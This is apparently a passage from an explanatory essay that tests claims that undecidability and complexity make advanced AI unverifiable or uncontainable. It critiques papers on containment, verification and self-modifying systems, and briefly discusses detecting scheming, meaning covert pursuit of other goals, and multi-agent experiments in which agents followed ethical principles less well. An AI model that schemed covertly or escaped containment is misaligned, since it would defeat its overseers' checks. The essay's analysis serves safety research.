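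The strongest published result is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. The simplest version tracks averages and overall variance. More accurate versions also track how the units vary together and how far their joint distribution departs from a normal one.

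Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method reaches the same error as sampling in less time, by a factor proportional to the number of units in a layer. This holds on average over random weights, once the required error is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for estimating the probability of rarer events.

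These networks are untrained, however, so they contain no learned algorithm to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still has to find the structure that training adds and use it to improve the estimates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and adds that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

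A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that explanations of a network's good performance would reliably include scheming, the covert pursuit of other goals, because scheming may contribute nothing to that performance. The matching sampling principle is a promising way to avoid the worst-case theorems, but the evidence for it comes from problems much easier than the one ARC wants to solve.

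### When the answer is too long or there are several

Even if every question in this section had a fast algorithm, there might still be no explanation short enough for a person to read. A table of answers to every combination of 20 yes/no inputs has about a million entries, and very few such tables have a much shorter description, just as very few large state graphs do.

Many behaviours of trained networks may have short explanations, because the networks are not random tables. But a model that has memorised a million unrelated phone numbers can't have an exact explanation much shorter than the list of numbers. ARC expects that an explanation of a whole network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Reading the parameters of a trillion-parameter model at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

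A short description of a network can also fail to explain it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned board games by playing against itself, without any data from human games. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed are therefore enough, in principle, to reproduce the whole network. Someone who reads that very short description still won't know why AlphaZero prefers one move to another.

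A decision can also have too many explanations. The loan applicant has four smallest sufficient reasons, and two of them share no features. Savings and a permanent job guarantee the loan, and so do a steady income and a clean credit history. The bank could truthfully give either pair as the reason for its decision.

With neural circuits, the explanations can even appear to conflict. In the toy network, {v1} and {v2, v4} are both minimal and both match the network on every input. Suppose x is the applicant's sex, which the law forbids the bank to use. The first circuit copies y without using x, while the second compares x with y and combines the results to recover y. Testing outputs cannot show which circuit correctly explains the network, because both always give the right output. Removing single units doesn't show this either, because removing any one of v1 to v5 changes some of the network's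 outputs.

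## Test the claim that undecidability makes advanced AI unverifiable

Several researchers have argued from the theorems of Turing and Rice that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI system is safe. The best-known version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. The paper defines containment as stopping the system from acting whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise.

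### From halting to harm

Suppose that a function `harm(R, D)` could always tell whether a program R harms humans when it runs on an input D, which describes the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to this program:

```
void haltHarm(String t, String i) {
    simulate(t, i);    // cannot affect the outside world
    harmHumans();
}
```

The simulation is harmless, so the program does harm if and only if t halts on i. `harm` would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This proof is correct, but it covers all programs, so applying it to a superintelligence requires another premise. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that it may receive any input from the world, and that one of its possible operations harms humans.

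This is a better argument than applying Rice's theorem directly, because a question about one program can be undecidable if it covers infinitely many inputs. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether a universal Turing machine halts on it.

Some questions about a system remain decidable even if it can simulate any Turing machine. If we change the last line of `haltHarm` to print "done", no algorithm can decide for every input whether the new program prints "done", but anyone can see that it never prints "danger". Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. Even if they are right, that behaviour may have nothing to do with safety.

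Deciding which inputs lead to harm can be undecidable only if the system does harm on some of them. If a system never does harm, a function that always returns false is right about every input. Finding out whether a system never does harm is the hard part, but that question is about one program, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge raised a related objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER argues that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. It also notes that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, yet we hardly call people unpredictable in principle. The first point is right in principle, but many current AI agents write and run their own code. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this could be a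 great source of risk.

The theorem also assumes a perfect tool. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that any practical tool will have at least a small error rate, and that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee "null catastrophic risk" from another. But a sound tool can avoid approving any harmful program by answering "unknown" about some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show how many harmless programs would get that answer, and a tool that approved almost nothing would be useless, a point Alfonseca and colleagues make about other strict safety measures.

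They also argue that a superintelligence must be harder to inspect than the five-state busy beaver machines, about 40 of which were unsolved when they wrote. Blanchard and colleagues have since published a proof that settles all of them. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty, since CompCert is far larger than a five-state machine and people have proved it correct.

In *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society told the public that no single algorithm can determine whether "an AI" would harm the world. This claim is broader than the theorem, which shows only that no single algorithm can give the correct answer for every program.

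### A survey of impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of theorems and conjectures and marks which have been proved. It lists the containment result as proved, along with "unverifiability", Yampolskiy's earlier claim that there are fundamental limits on verifying software, intelligent agents and mathematical proofs. It describes both as corollaries of Rice's theorem.

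The claim that undecidability prevents verification is right for software if the tool must always answer correctly about every program. It can't be right for formal proofs, because proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq check a written proof step by step, and that always finishes. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that undecidability theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security, but this holds only for a method that must provide a guarantee for every secure program. The proof of the seL4 kernel is a guarantee about one program, although it depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware.

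The survey treats other results more carefully. Yampolskiy argued that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence, but the survey notes that his proof works only under "degenerate conditions", in which an order refers to itself. The same proof would show that nobody can fully control another person, or even themselves, by giving literal orders, so it can't establish that AI is especially hard to control.

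### Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot

The most ambitious version comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He assumes that an AGI must be Turing-complete and able to modify itself. He then argues that no method can certify the alignment of such systems, meaning that they behave as humans intend, while being sound, complete and fast. The argument rests on four results:

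| Result | Question it covers | What must be unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Does this program have the safety property? | Memory |
| Gödel's theorem | Do these axioms settle every statement about whole numbers? | The range of numbers |
| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | Is this statement true in every finite structure? | The size of the structures |
| PSPACE-hardness | Does this finite system meet this specification? | Nothing |

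Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's theorem to argue that an AGI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it from a given set of axioms. This is possible, as we saw with programs that never halt. But Gödel's theorem also applies to the logics of Isabelle and Rocq, since they include arithmetic, and people have still used them to verify seL4 and CompCert. Showing that the safety of a particular AI system is unprovable would take a separate argument.

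Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to address the objection that real computers are finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a given statement of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. As in the tiling proofs, a first-order statement can describe a grid that records a Turing machine's run until it halts. Some finite grid fits the description if and only if the machine halts, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts. Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them.

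But "every finite structure" includes structures of any finite size, which brings back the unlimited memory that the objection had removed. If the structures can have at most a million elements, there are finitely many to check, so the question is decidable. Even without a limit, a particular statement may have a short proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of any one fixed, finite system is decidable.

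He adds that deciding it can be PSPACE-hard, and illustrates the difficulty with ordinary chess, which he says has about 10⁴⁴ positions. He claims that finding an efficient method for this game is equivalent to settling whether P equals PSPACE. But complexity classes apply to chess generalized to boards of every size, not to the 8 × 8 board alone. Draughts on an n × n board, for example, is EXPTIME-complete, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the 8 × 8 game is a draw with perfect play, without searching all of its 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

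Gumbau Mezquita also claims that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications cannot be checked in less than exponential time, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. The assumption still implies his main conclusion about finite systems, that no method is sound, complete and polynomial-time for all systems and specifications. Tool builders already have to choose which of these properties to give up when they verify ordinary software.

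### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a safe system will stay safe when it changes its own code. He represents self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that under certain conditions, mainly that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe or staying unsafe through the update. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

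A small counterexample shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose "safe" means returning an even number on every input. The system starts as a program that always returns 0, and each update adds 2 to its output, so it returns 0, then 2, then 4, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it stays safe forever because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.

To satisfy the conditions of the theorem, we can add an exception to the rule: if a program gives different answers for inputs 0 and 1, its successor always returns 1. Now no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change its safety. But the programs in our sequence give the same answer for both inputs, so the exception never applies to them. Gumbau Mezquita wrongly applies a result about all programs to one sequence of programs.

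He also argues that only another AGI could check an AGI, and that the second would need a third to check it, and so on without end. But a checker can be much simpler than what it checks. The part of Lean that checks proofs is a small, fixed program, yet Lean can check a 17-million-line proof. A checker would only have to verify a proof that an AGI is safe, though finding that proof may be very hard.

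### Systems designed to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can verify every AI system, but argue that designers don't need one. They propose starting with a finite set of components that have proved properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Designers could build infinitely many systems this way, each with its own proof. For example, if a network's last step forces its output to lie between 0 and 1, the output will be in that range whatever the rest of the network computes.

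They also want every system to halt by design. A language model that runs in a loop would be guaranteed to halt if a counter stopped the loop after a fixed number of rounds.

A system that is guaranteed to halt can still have other properties that are undecidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues claim. Every call to the function `watch` halts, and so does every run of a transformer encoder, but some questions about all their possible inputs are undecidable. A fixed limit on the total number of steps makes such questions decidable, but the limit is useful only if it is small enough. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable time frame, but that many steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

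They also suggest giving the system a goal with a penalty that grows over time, so that after some point continuing is never worthwhile. They say that this mathematically guarantees halting, but it does so only if the trained system pursues the goal its designers specified, which is what they set out to verify.

They acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned. Their reply still shows that undecidability alone cannot make all advanced AI unverifiable, because it does not limit what people can prove about systems designed to be verified.

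### Whether such systems could be useful

Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted programs would be too weak to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They expect a superintelligence to be written in a Turing-complete language and to take the state of the world as its input. The language is not a serious obstacle to verification, because people have verified seL4, which is written in C. The world is a bigger obstacle, because nobody knows how to specify harm exactly for a system that can affect so much. But this specification problem would remain even if halting were decidable.

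Training raises a more serious difficulty for the reply. We can prove that a network halts by checking each layer separately, because a sequence of computations that all finish will also finish. Checking layers separately can't show that the network is harmless, because no layer is harmful or harmless by itself. The same layers can form a harmless network or a harmful one depending on their parameters, and training chooses those parameters according to how the whole network performs. Melo and colleagues intend to apply their method to language models, but their paper only restates known theorems and contains no experiments.

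Großmann argues that individually aligned systems may not be aligned when combined, and cites experiments in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. He admits that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned, so the experiments don't refute Melo and colleagues. They do suggest that designers would have to prove that a property still holds when agents interact.

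The theorems don't rule out a system that is both verifiable and as capable as today's trained models, but no one has come close to building one, so whether it can be done is still an open question.

### Does computational hardness make a stronger argument?

Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable, relying on computational hardness as well as undecidability. Besides the results on ReLU networks and transformers, he cites a 2025 paper by Yao that identifies settings where verifying a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) also includes a computational barrier among its five "pillars of impossibility".

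The hardness premise covers more of the systems that people use, because it doesn't require unlimited memory and so still applies when finite memory makes every question decidable. But it supports a weaker conclusion. Undecidability rules out a perfect general tool, however long it runs, and depends on no unproved assumption. NP-hardness rules out only a perfect tool that always finishes in polynomial time, and only if P differs from NP. This is compatible with tools such as α,β-CROWN, which can take exponential time but are fast enough on many networks.

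Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He defends relying on these results because a general guarantee must also cover rare and difficult cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that if a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative.

"Worst case" means different things in safety and in complexity theory. Safety depends on the worst input a particular system might receive, whereas NP-hardness concerns the hardest system a verifier might have to check. A verifier that fails on some specially built networks can therefore still prove that another network behaves correctly on every input in a given range, however rare.

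Both meanings apply if someone designs a system to be hard to analyse, like the function `locked` with its hidden key. The verifier should then expect the worst case. NP-hardness proofs don't establish whether ordinary training can produce systems this hard to analyse, so that has to be tested empirically.

Großmann concludes more narrowly that these results limit the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended conditions. This is correct if the procedure must be complete. To show that nobody can verify a particular advanced system, he would need evidence about that system. His strongest objections to guarantees do not depend on these results. For example, in 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving quantitative safety guarantees relative to a model of the world, and Großmann replies that such a model may be inaccurate in an open and changing environment.
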